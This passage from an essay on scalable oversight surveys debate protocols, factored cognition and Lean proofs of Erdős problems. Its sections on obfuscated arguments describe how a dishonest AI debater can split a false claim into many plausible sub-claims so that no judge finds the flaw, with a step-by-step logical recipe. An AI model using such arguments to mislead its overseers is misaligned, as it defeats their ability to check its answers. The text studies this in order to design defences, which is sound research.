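The errors were not entirely independent even here. In early tests, the model tended to go wrong when its answers became very long or broke the required format, so the system threw such answers away and asked again. Without this filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than chance would predict. Even with it, one move needed 18 votes, and the sample answers for that move show a shared misreading. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the model sometimes read a list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the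 top disk, which was actually disk 2, and proposed putting disk 13 there. Two wrong answers made this illegal move and differed only in the notation for the new position. The system counted them separately, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

Voting also requires that no wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If 60% of judges would accept a bad step, waiting for a lead of three votes raises the chance that it passes to 77%. Ought's judges often leaned towards accepting false claims, and more votes would have made those claims more likely to pass, so a veto worked better. Voting works in the Towers of Hanoi because each step has one right answer and the model nearly always finds it, so its occasional mistakes are easily outvoted.

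### Finding the split

Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance how large a step should be and gave every call the same correct strategy. Their result shows that voting can suppress errors in nodes when the split is already right, but not that models can find such a split. They acknowledge this, distinguishing executing a plan from having the insight needed to come up with one. They also ask whether some important problems can't be cut into small enough steps, or can't feasibly be cut that way by anyone.

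In a small additional experiment, the model chose the splits itself while multiplying two numbers of five or six digits. Several calls each proposed two simpler problems and a way to combine their results, and further calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but there are standard ways to split a multiplication, and it's easy to test whether a proposed split works. Voting can also only select from the splits that were proposed.

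Researchers studying something else often remove this difficulty on purpose. The main experiments in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) use splits that people had checked by hand, so that bad splits wouldn't distort the comparison. In a separate check of 120 splits written by a fairly large open model, most were usable, but weaker models were less dependable. Success with hand-checked splits is therefore weak evidence that a system will succeed when it has to find its own.

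Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, measured how much the splitting matters. In their system, one model splits a factual question into sub-questions, a second searches Wikipedia for answers to them, and a third, which stays the same throughout, writes the final answer. They tested it on 3,869 questions. With the weakest search model, replacing the weakest splitter with the strongest raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. With the strongest splitter, replacing the weakest search model with the strongest raised it only from 39.2% to 41.8%. The difference is large, but the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the splitter also reads the search results and decides when to stop, and Cai and colleagues didn't test a strong search model with a weak splitter.

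One of their questions asks for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The strong splitter asked who his father was, then who his father's mother was, and got the right answer. The weak splitter asked who his mother was, and the search model correctly answered Anne Livingstone. The splitter then asked for her parents, and the system gave the wrong grandmother. Every search result was accurate, so a vote on each one would only have confirmed it. The model that wrote the final answer gave the wrong name even though it had been given the original question, including the word "paternal", along with the sub-questions about the mother's side.

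## Arguments with a false conclusion and no visibly bad step

The system that traced Hugh Montgomerie's family through his mother made an unintentional mistake, which anyone could have found by comparing its questions with the word "paternal". An AI that deliberately argues for a false answer can split the question so that nobody can find the mistake, not even an expert who knows the answer is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe running into this problem, the obfuscated argument problem, while testing debate with human debaters and judges.

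### The physics debates

The debaters argued about physics problems that were too hard for the judges. The first judges, hired online, were often careless or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. These people also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would still need the debate.

Barnes and Christiano first encountered simpler tricks and found rules against them. A dishonest debater could use a word vaguely and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules therefore let the opponent question a copy of that debater, who didn't know how the debate had continued and couldn't adjust the answer to fit. (With human debaters, a teammate stood in for the copy.) A debater could also make claims that were all true but misleading together. The opponent could then dispute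 whether the claims supported the answer. The second expert in Ought's experiment couldn't do this when a sub-claim was missing.

None of these rules helped against obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying. They drew three of them as trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw apart from looking over every node. These impressions come from playing the game a lot. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how often such arguments won, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

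The honest arguments didn't look any better. One honest tree had about 30 nodes when less than half of it was written out. At the bottom of that tree, the debaters' probabilities for a claim never differed by more than about four percentage points. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

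### A number whose factors nobody can find

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. No known program for ordinary computers can find the factors of such a number in a reasonable time. But quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding any factors.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors in that range. She splits her claim in two: there is no factor in the lower half of the range, and there is none in the upper half. Bob has run a quick primality test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he could always tell, he could keep splitting the false claim and factor RSA-2048 after about 1,024 splits.

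Alice used the same kind of split when she counted the primes below 2²⁰, but that helped Bob, because he could count the primes in each half himself. Here he has to guess which half is false. If he guesses at every split, his chance of ending at the false claim is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. He will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim, that some number with about 300 digits doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge checks this by division, finds that Alice is right, and awards her the debate.

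Bob can give a proof that the quick test is reliable. But Alice can respond just as he did, by saying she is sure the proof contains a mistake although she can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments, each challenged by a debater who can't point to a mistake. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be right, and any step in Alice's argument will almost certainly be right too.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this particular trick would succeed. Bob could explain that his proof is much easier to check than RSA-2048 is to factor, so a failed search for mistakes is meaningful evidence that there are none, while a failed search for factors is very little evidence. This difference was harder to explain in the physics debates. An expert may distrust an approach because years of solving problems make them feel it will get messy, and a layperson can't check that feeling. Barnes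 and Christiano suspect that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more answers than they could defend with an argument a layperson can follow at every step.

The opponent can know that the argument has a flaw because they have a separate reason to reject its conclusion. The dishonest debater deliberately splits the argument into steps that this reason has no bearing on.

### How to build one

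Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, for example that a certain very remote digit of pi is even. Then she argues for two claims, A and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is false when A is true and true when A is false. So exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, and nobody knows which.

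She then splits both claims in the same way, with two more toss-ups, B and C. This gives four claims, in which the arrow means "if ..., then":

| | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A and B false | true | **false** | true | true |

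After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Again exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every inference from the parts to the whole is valid. A judge who looks at one claim and gives it a 99.9% chance of being true has judged it correctly, but the conclusion is certainly false.

Voting could have removed most of the risk in the 200-node tree, but it would do nothing here because there is nothing wrong with any single judgement. The choice of decomposition makes the tree unreliable. Spot checks don't help much either, because checking 100 of the 1,024 claims finds the false one less than 10% of the time.

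The method is less exact in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, they either are defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

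Amplification has a similar weakness, as Barnes points out in a comment on the report. A question can be split into a tree of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer, and it isn't always possible to tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

### The opponent that debate needs

A simple mathematical model of factored cognition makes debate's assumptions clearer. The model gives a number to each statement that a particular person can consider. The number measures how hard the statement is for that person to verify, on a scale where they can manage anything up to 1. An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, plus the further statement that they imply the original. Bob can therefore dispute an inference in the same way as a fact.

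In an ideal debate, Alice explains her answer, Bob points to one of the statements in the explanation, Alice explains that one, and so on until she stops and the judge has to verify the last statement. If both debaters are perfect, it is possible to prove exactly which true answers Alice can defend. They are the statements of difficulty 1 or less, every statement she can explain using only those, every statement she can explain using the enlarged set, and so on. She can't defend a false answer, because any explanation of a false statement contains at least one false statement, and a perfect Bob always points to a false one.

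The RSA-2048 argument breaks the assumption about Bob. The judge can easily check any claim at the bottom of Alice's tree, because each check takes only one division. The only hard part is finding the right claim to check, and the model includes no measure of that difficulty.

The model also shows why the choice of split matters more in amplification. Alice already has an answer and looks for the clearest way to explain it, while a person in amplification must split the question before knowing the answer. If only one of 10,000 possible splits leads to easy sub-questions, and the person has time to consider 100 at random, they will find the good one 1% of the time, even though an easy explanation exists.

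The model explicitly leaves out ambiguity, and it has no way to define terms. Each statement in the model is a fixed meaning rather than a string of words, so "The output has the same items as the input" would be two statements, one about sets and one about counts, and no judge could confuse them. The model therefore can't be used to study the error that spoiled the factored version of the sorting argument, or to compare that error with a wrong definition in Lean.

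### Writing out the whole argument

Barnes and Christiano mention a remedy that works, in which both debaters write out their complete arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge checks every step. This requires that the debaters be able to write out the complete argument, whereas the original hope for debate was that following one path would be enough to trust an argument far too long for anyone to write.

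Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, made a protocol out of this idea and proved theorems about it. Their debates concern a procedure written in ordinary language, such as a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some of its steps call for human judgement, for instance to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The moves are:

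1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a human would answer.
2. Bob reads everything and names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, and asks a human if necessary. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

The theorem is that the honest debater can always win this game, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Winning takes the honest debater only a little more work than carrying out the procedure, and the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. The result still holds if Alice has to think up the plan herself, in which case she starts by writing down the plan and its justification.

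Obfuscation fails in this format because Bob can read the whole argument, down to steps that a human could judge. To defend her claim about RSA-2048, Alice would have to write out a check for every candidate in a range of about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers, which she can't do, so she loses.

People often disagree about a step, so a second theorem treats human judgement as random. Alice might leave a study out of the review and predict that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in thousands of predictions could add up, so the theorem also requires that if every predicted share is within one percentage point of the truth, the probability of the final answer moves by at most *K* points, for some number *K*. The number of human answers grows with *K*², but not with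 the length of the procedure. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step. The proof was meant to show that some fixed number is enough, so a more careful analysis could probably reduce this a lot.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this second theorem in Lean, and they tell readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the ones in the Lean version. The kernel can confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that real people and models satisfy them. One assumption is that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, and the researchers concede that this may overestimate AI systems. They also leave open what happens if people are wrong about some of the questions. After training, no human takes part. The user trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob has no objection, and so relies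 on Bob being able and willing to object.

The length of the argument may be the bigger obstacle in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, points out that a model may solve a problem in a few steps with shortcuts it learned in training, while a version that humans could judge might be about as long as all the training data. Writing out only the disputed part shortens the argument but can leave a false claim hidden. Suppose the model's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 human-sized steps to justify. Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she writes out the 1,000 steps behind it, for a total of 2,000 instead of a million. But this also lets her make claims that neither of them can verify, exactly one of which is false, and Bob would have to ask for all million steps to find it.

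The post suggests that Bob could respond by giving Alice similar problems, each built around a solution he already knows. In the factoring example, he might multiply two large primes and ask her whether the product has a factor in a given range. If she can't answer, the judge has good reason to doubt that she knows the answer for RSA-2048. This approach works only for some kinds of problem.

### Putting a probability on each piece

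Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. In their protocol, which they first published in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026, he no longer has to find the false claim. He only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into a few sub-claims.
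3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. They then split that sub-claim in the same way.
5. At the bottom, a human judges the last claim.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his figure is too high or too low, and loses the same amount if she gets the direction wrong. This applies at the bottom level, where the human's answer counts as the truth, and at each level above, where Bob's figure for a claim has to be consistent with his figures for its parts.

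For RSA-2048, Bob says that Alice's two claims each have a 50% chance of being true, and that there is no chance that both are. To exploit this, Alice would have to know which 50% estimate is too high. She can't factor the number either, so she can't tell.

The main theorem has two parts. First, for any strategy Alice uses, even one that obfuscates, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who keeps her average payoff under a limit, and the limit falls as she answers more questions wrongly. Second, an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed amount against any Bob if she knows the answers to all the sub-questions and her split is stable. Together, these mean that if training settles into the right kind of equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly.

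A split is stable with parameter *ρ* (rho) if small errors in the parts can cause only moderately larger errors in the whole. If each sub-answer has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the combined answer must have at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works. Suppose 8 of 12 studies are favourable. If 2 of those 8 are worthless, only 6 of the 12 are left in favour, which is not a majority. If those 2 are picked at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being worthless, while the claim about the majority is certain to fail. The claim is four times as likely to fail as each favourable study, so *ρ* is 4.

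The same calculation gives very different results for other claims with 12 parts:

| Claim | Fewest parts that can overturn it | *ρ* | *ρ*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 steps of a derivation are right | 1 | 12 | 1,728 |
| Most of 12 studies are favourable (8 are) | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Most of 12 studies are favourable (all 12 are) | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The last column shows roughly how many debates it takes, in a three-level tree, before training can noticeably reward honesty. For the derivation, this number is no better than if Bob had picked sub-claims at random in an ordinary debate.

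If Alice knows a true answer but can't find a stable split for it, she loses. The protocol can't distinguish her delicate but correct argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. This is safer than accepting both, but the protocol then excludes obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting some honest ones that resemble them. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the fuzzier ones.

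The theorem is also about average payoffs over many questions, so it is less useful to someone who wants to check one particular answer. It shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and the proof constructs him by a method that nobody could run, because it requires knowing the true answers in advance. The "somewhat more computing power" could also be a very large amount, because a split into 12 parts contributes a factor of about 825 billion to the proven bound.

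The 2025 version also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. That definition used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the probability of each sub-claim by itself. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake. Before then, anyone who relied on the theorem would have been relying on a faulty definition, and a reader of a Lean theorem runs the same risk.

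### One prover and a spot check

Both protocols need a capable opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Their approach uses only one system. It builds on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The classic results on interactive proofs don't apply to procedures that consult a human, because they require a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has such a description of human judgement.

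In one of their protocols, the moves are:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and lists every question she would put to a human, with the answers. She sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that she can't change it later.
2. She proves, again by cryptography, that a list with this fingerprint leads to the result she claims.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the human and accepts only if the answers agree.

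This works if the procedure is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if no more than a certain fraction of the human answers change. The theorem is that the number of questions the verifier has to ask then depends on that fraction, not on the length of the list. Suppose a procedure uses a million human judgements and its result can withstand errors in 1% of them. To get a false result accepted, Alice has to falsify more than 10,000 answers, and a check of 500 random entries would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. In this version, the verifier also has to assume that Alice can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions without this assumption, but those versions take more rounds and more work.

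Robustness can't be dropped altogether. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind can cover every procedure. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. An obfuscated argument, with one decisive falsehood among a thousand true claims, is such a case, so assuming robustness excludes it. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that instead requires the source of the answers to have a certain algebraic structure. The verifier then needs to ask only one question. A database can be given this structure, but it's hard to see why human judgement would have it.

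One suggestion is to make procedures robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This corrects scattered errors, but not a misreading that most of the answers share.

### Where these protocols put the trust

Like formal proof, all three protocols let the user trust a few things instead of thousands of separate judgements, most of which nobody will ever look at. But the things left to trust are different in kind from those in formal proof, because each protocol defines the right answer to a step as what a human would say, or what a model predicts a human would say. If people tend to get a certain kind of question wrong, the protocol will carry their error up to the root without any sign of trouble.

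The user also has to trust that Alice can write the split out in full, that it's stable, or that it's robust. For the drug studies, this assumption can be checked by counting. For an argument about public transit or the design of a contract, somebody would have to work out how errors in hundreds of sub-answers could combine, which may be as hard to judge as the original question. A formal statement can be wrong too, but the user can at least read it in a file.

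### Why the trick fails in Lean

Alice's first split from the recipe looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem from_parts (A F : Prop) (h₁ : A) (h₂ : A → F) : F :=
  h₂ h₁
```

The kernel correctly accepts this, because the theorem is only that F holds if A holds and A implies F. Both assumptions are part of the formal statement, where the user can see them. To prove F outright, Alice has to prove both assumptions, and one of them is false. Barring a bug in Lean or a contradiction in its logic, that one has no proof. Nobody knows which one is false, but this doesn't matter because the kernel requires a proof of every claim, even if Alice keeps splitting until she has 1,024 of them. If she declares the claims as axioms, they appear in the list of axioms.

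A claim that is 99.9% likely to be true is a good claim in a debate, but in a Lean proof it is a gap until it is proved. An AI can still write a formal proof too long and convoluted for any human to follow, but this doesn't help it prove something false.

Lean has the same drawback as the 2023 protocol, since somebody has to write the complete argument, and Lean also requires it to be in a formal language. Bob could do this for RSA-2048, because the proof that it isn't prime is short enough to write. The physics debaters would have found it much harder. They would first have had to turn a question about an iceberg into a formal statement, and their reasons for believing the answer were often intuitions they couldn't spell out even in English.

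## Erdős problems proved in Lean: whether the right statement was proved

Mathematical questions are much easier to state in Lean than questions about icebergs, but even a short one can be stated incorrectly. Some of the clearest cases come from the many problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, often in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these problems on a website that also records which ones people or AI systems have solved.

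### Two versions of problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, shared the news in the Lean community's online chat and asked whether it was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the Lean statement was right, because there seemed to be an issue with it. He also wanted someone to check that the answer wasn't already in an old paper. Lean's kernel can't check either point. The statement came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains and that Buzzard had helped audit before its release.

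Bloom answered less than three hours later. The proof was correct, and it solved a problem that Erdős had published in two collections in 1997. But the problem had two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one. The harder version comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996), and as far as Bloom could see, the proof had no bearing on it.

Both versions ask which whole numbers are sums of powers of certain bases:

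- **Easier version.** Let 3 ≤ *d*₁ < … < *d*ᵣ be whole numbers with 1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1. Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum *a*₁ + … + *a*ᵣ, where each *a*ᵢ is either 0 or a sum of different powers of *d*ᵢ, starting from *d*ᵢ⁰ = 1?
- **Harder version.** Suppose also that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases, and choose any *k* ≥ 1. Is the answer still yes if the powers of each base start from *d*ᵢᵏ?

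The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the conditions, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the easier version each base contributes a 1, so there are three 1s to use. In the harder version with *k* = 1, there are none:

| | Powers up to 50 | Numbers up to 50 that are not sums of them |
|---|---|---|
| Easier version | 1, 3, 9, 27; 1, 4, 16; 1, 7, 49 | None |
| Harder version, *k* = 1 | 3, 9, 27; 4, 16; 7, 49 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 15, 17, 18, 21, 22, 24, 33, 42, 44, 45, 48 |

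The easier version has a short proof. Add the powers one at a time in increasing order. Suppose every number from 0 to *T*, the total of the powers added so far, is a sum of some of them, and let *x* be the next power. If *T* is at least *x* − 1, then adding *x* extends the range to *T* + *x*. *T* is always large enough, because the powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), and by the condition on the bases, these amounts add up to at least *x* − 1 over all the bases. For example, with bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers below 16 are 1, 3 and 9, then 1 and 4, then 1 and 7. Their total is 26, which is more than the 15 needed.

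Without the 1s this argument fails, since no sum equals 1 or 2, and more gaps appear among larger numbers. The harder version asks whether the gaps eventually stop. It also needs the condition about common divisors, because if all the bases were even, every sum would be even.

The difference looks small in Lean, where the easier statement ends with `sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0` and the harder one with `sumsOfDistinctPowers d k`. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists the easier statement as solved by Boris Alexeev using Aristotle and the harder one only as a conjecture, which seems to be still open.

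Buzzard's suspicion about the Lean statement also seems to have been justified. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the collection, reports that the statement of problem 124 at first contained an unintended extra assumption. An extra assumption makes a theorem weaker, so Aristotle could have proved something weaker than even the easier version. Its proof happened not to use the assumption, so the proof works without it.

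It is less clear whether Erdős meant to ask the easier version. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder one in mind, known that the easier one had a simple answer, and miswritten the problem in 1997. He called this pure speculation and gave a reason to doubt it: the 1996 paper doesn't mention the simple answer, so Erdős and his three coauthors may have overlooked it. Nobody in the discussion found a mistake in Aristotle's proof. The doubts were about which question it answered and how much that question mattered.

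### Three ways to miss the target

Problem 124 may contain two separate faults: an assumption that somebody wrongly added in Lean, and a question that Erdős himself may have put wrongly. Firsching and colleagues distinguish such faults by where they arise. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 of them:

| Where the fault arose | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The original was clear, but the Lean version means something else | 252 | A definition of "odd coefficients" that no polynomial meets |
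| The original was accurate but left something out | 23 | Problem 978, which needed extra conditions |
| The original was not what its author meant | 16 | Problem 918, whose wording changed as people repeated it |

Most mistranslations come from missing a detail of the original or of Lean. The definition in the first row required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In ordinary mathematics, 1 + *x* + 3*x*² has odd coefficients. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above the highest power that occurs are all 0, which is even. So no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem that began "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true automatically. The corrected definition checks only the coefficients up to the highest power. Another mistranslation came from a misplaced bracket. The original question was whether a certain ratio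 has an infinite upper limit, but the Lean version put "= ∞" inside the brackets and so took the upper limit of a sequence of yes-or-no claims.

Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so the meaning of a question can depend on the type of the answer. Firsching and colleagues give the example of 1/2 × 2. If a solver answers with a fraction, Lean treats the other numbers as fractions too, and the correct answer is 1. If the solver answers with a natural number, Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, and the correct answer is 0. Firsching and colleagues prevent this by fixing the type of the answer in advance.

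Problem 978 is different because the original question was incomplete. It asked whether a polynomial *f* takes infinitely many values that are free of (*k* − 2)th powers. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed more conditions: *k* must be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and no prime may have a (*k* − 2)th power that divides every value of *f*. Without the last condition, the answer could be no for a trivial reason. Mathematicians often leave out such conditions because their readers will supply them, but in Lean they have to be stated. Formalizing the question therefore improved the original, and Bloom's website now has the longer version.

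If the original problem is misstated, a Lean version can be faithful to it and still be the wrong thing to prove. (Firsching and colleagues call such a version unfaithful, because they compare it with what the author intended rather than what the author wrote.) Problem 124 is an example if Erdős did miswrite it in 1997. In 15 of the 16 corrected cases, the statement had changed as people copied it from one publication to the next, usually because of a typo. In the same discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers said that the literal statement of such a problem tends to turn out much easier than the intended one, and someone then has to reword it so that the easy argument no longer works.

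These faults take different knowledge to find. Someone who reads Lean well can find a mistranslation by comparing it with the original. Finding a missing condition takes knowledge of the field, and finding a misstated question may take a search through old papers. Amster and colleagues tested a model that only compared the Lean version with the English text. Such a model can't find a misstated question, because the two texts agree.

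Mistranslations make up 87% of the corrected faults but probably a smaller share of all faults, because they are the easiest to find.

### What nine proofs settled

In 2026 George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that were then in Formal Conjectures. It settled nine of them with Lean proofs. Firsching and colleagues describe this as resolving nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, went through the results and found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, two of which were still open:

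| Problem | What the proofs settled | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem | Solved |
| 26 | A weaker version, which is false | Solved |
| 741 | One part, for two of three meanings of "density" | Marked as solved |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős had also posed | Open |

The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. The even numbers, for example, have density one half. The set of numbers with an odd number of digits has no exact density, because its share never settles down. It contains about 91% of the numbers up to 999, 9% of those up to 9,999, and 91% of those up to 99,999. For such sets, mathematicians use the upper density, which is the highest value the share keeps coming close to however far one counts (here 10/11), or the lower density, which is the lowest such value (here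 1/11).

Part of problem 741 says "density" without specifying which kind. The system proved that the answer is no for exact density and yes for upper density. The answer for lower density was unknown. Each Lean proof was correct, and the answers differ because the English wording is ambiguous, not because anyone misread the Lean.

"Density" is ambiguous here, as "the same items" was in the sorting argument. Readers of a Lean statement can see which meaning its writer chose, but not whether it was the right one. Bloom's website marks problem 741 as solved even though the version with lower density is open, and a mathematician who cares about that version could reasonably disagree with that label.

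Solving a variant settles the original problem only if the variant's answer implies the original's. For problem 26, the system disproved a weaker claim, proposed by the mathematician Tenenbaum. If the weaker claim is false, the original must be false too, so the result was stronger than the problem required. Problem 138 concerns how fast the van der Waerden numbers grow. *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* such that however one colours the numbers from 1 to *N* red or blue, *k* equally spaced numbers have the same colour. For example, *W*(3) is 9, because colouring eight numbers red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue avoids three equally spaced numbers of one colour, and no colouring of nine numbers does. The system answered one of Erdős's several questions about this growth, but that didn't settle the main question, which stayed open.

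Neither the headline "AI solves nine Erdős problems" nor a check by the Lean kernel shows which of these cases a proof falls into. Four of the seven problems were solved beyond dispute, which is a real achievement, but it took an expert on the problems to work out that number.

### Why a solved statement deserves extra suspicion

A faulty statement is often easier to settle than the real problem, so the solved statements in a collection are more likely to be faulty than the rest. Suppose a collection has Lean statements of 1,000 open problems, and 20 of them contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove or disprove. If a model settles all 20 but only 2% of the other 980, it produces about 40 results. About half of these answer the wrong question, although only 2% of the collection is faulty. If a better model settles 20% of the other 980, it produces about 216 results, and the share that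 answer the wrong question falls to about 9%.

These invented figures illustrate a real effect. The DeepMind team regularly runs automated provers on Formal Conjectures, and Firsching and colleagues report that when people inspect the results, they mainly find mistakes in the statements. People therefore check the statement by hand after any proof or disproof of an open problem in the collection.

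They also audited a sample of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest simpler results. At least 14 didn't match their originals. Seven of these were slightly different but no easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. If a model can only prove statements, not disprove them, false successes can come only from the three weaker ones. With open problems, a model may also try to disprove the statement, so it can also get an easy success when a mistake in the Lean version makes the statement false.

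Some users of such statements leave this check to their readers. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* is a post about AI-written proofs of conjectures from a large online database of number sequences. An AI had translated the conjectures into Lean, a process called autoformalization. The post uses the translations unchanged, with a note that most are probably all right but that readers should check any they plan to rely on. With 492 conjectures in the set, this may be the only practical policy, but a proof from the set is only a promising lead until someone has compared the Lean statement with the original conjecture.

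### FrontierMath Erdős and its checker

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, from September 2026, is more carefully designed and leaves the user little to take on trust after every check has passed. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, and a model succeeds by proving or disproving one of them in Lean.

Bloom chose the problems from 652 that were open in August 2026, looking for those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures. The other 18 are autoformalized, and Bloom reviewed each one to make sure it was faithful. He and Adamczewski fixed the statements before testing any model, so nobody could adjust a statement to fit a proof. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem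 in 2026, formal proofs also confirmed these famous results against statements that were already in Formal Conjectures.

Bloom also chose the most representative statement of a problem when Formal Conjectures offered several. Where Erdős had left several possible questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. Problem 138 is in the benchmark as the claim that *W*(*k*)^(1/*k*) grows without limit, which means that *W*(*k*) eventually outgrows 2ᵏ, 10ᵏ and every other such exponential. The same policy would have picked the harder version of problem 124. It protects against easy successes, but it relies on taste, and other experts might choose differently.

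The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians have shown that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark replaces the question with three conjectures, one for each number, that can each be proved or disproved. This also avoids a difficulty that Firsching and colleagues mention with questions that ask for a value. Lean can check that a proposed value is correct, but not that it is informative. An answer such as "the smallest number of colours that works" would be correct without identifying the number.

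To check a submission, the benchmark uses Comparator, a program maintained by the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator starts with two files, the trusted one with the conjecture and the untrusted one from the model. It makes four demands:

1. The theorem in the submission must be identical to the one in the trusted file (or to its negation, if the model is trying to disprove it).
2. All the definitions behind the statement must also be identical to the trusted versions, including those it uses only through other definitions.
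3. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which also rules out gaps filled with `sorry`.
4. The whole submission must pass through the kernel again from the beginning. Comparator doesn't rely on any earlier report that the proof was accepted.

In the sorting program, the second demand catches a change that the first would miss. Suppose the trusted file defines `SameItems` by counting how often each number occurs, while the submission defines it by comparing sets. The theorem's line is the same in both files, but Comparator rejects the submission because a definition used in the statement has changed. The model may still add helper definitions such as `Below`, because the theorem's statement doesn't depend on them.

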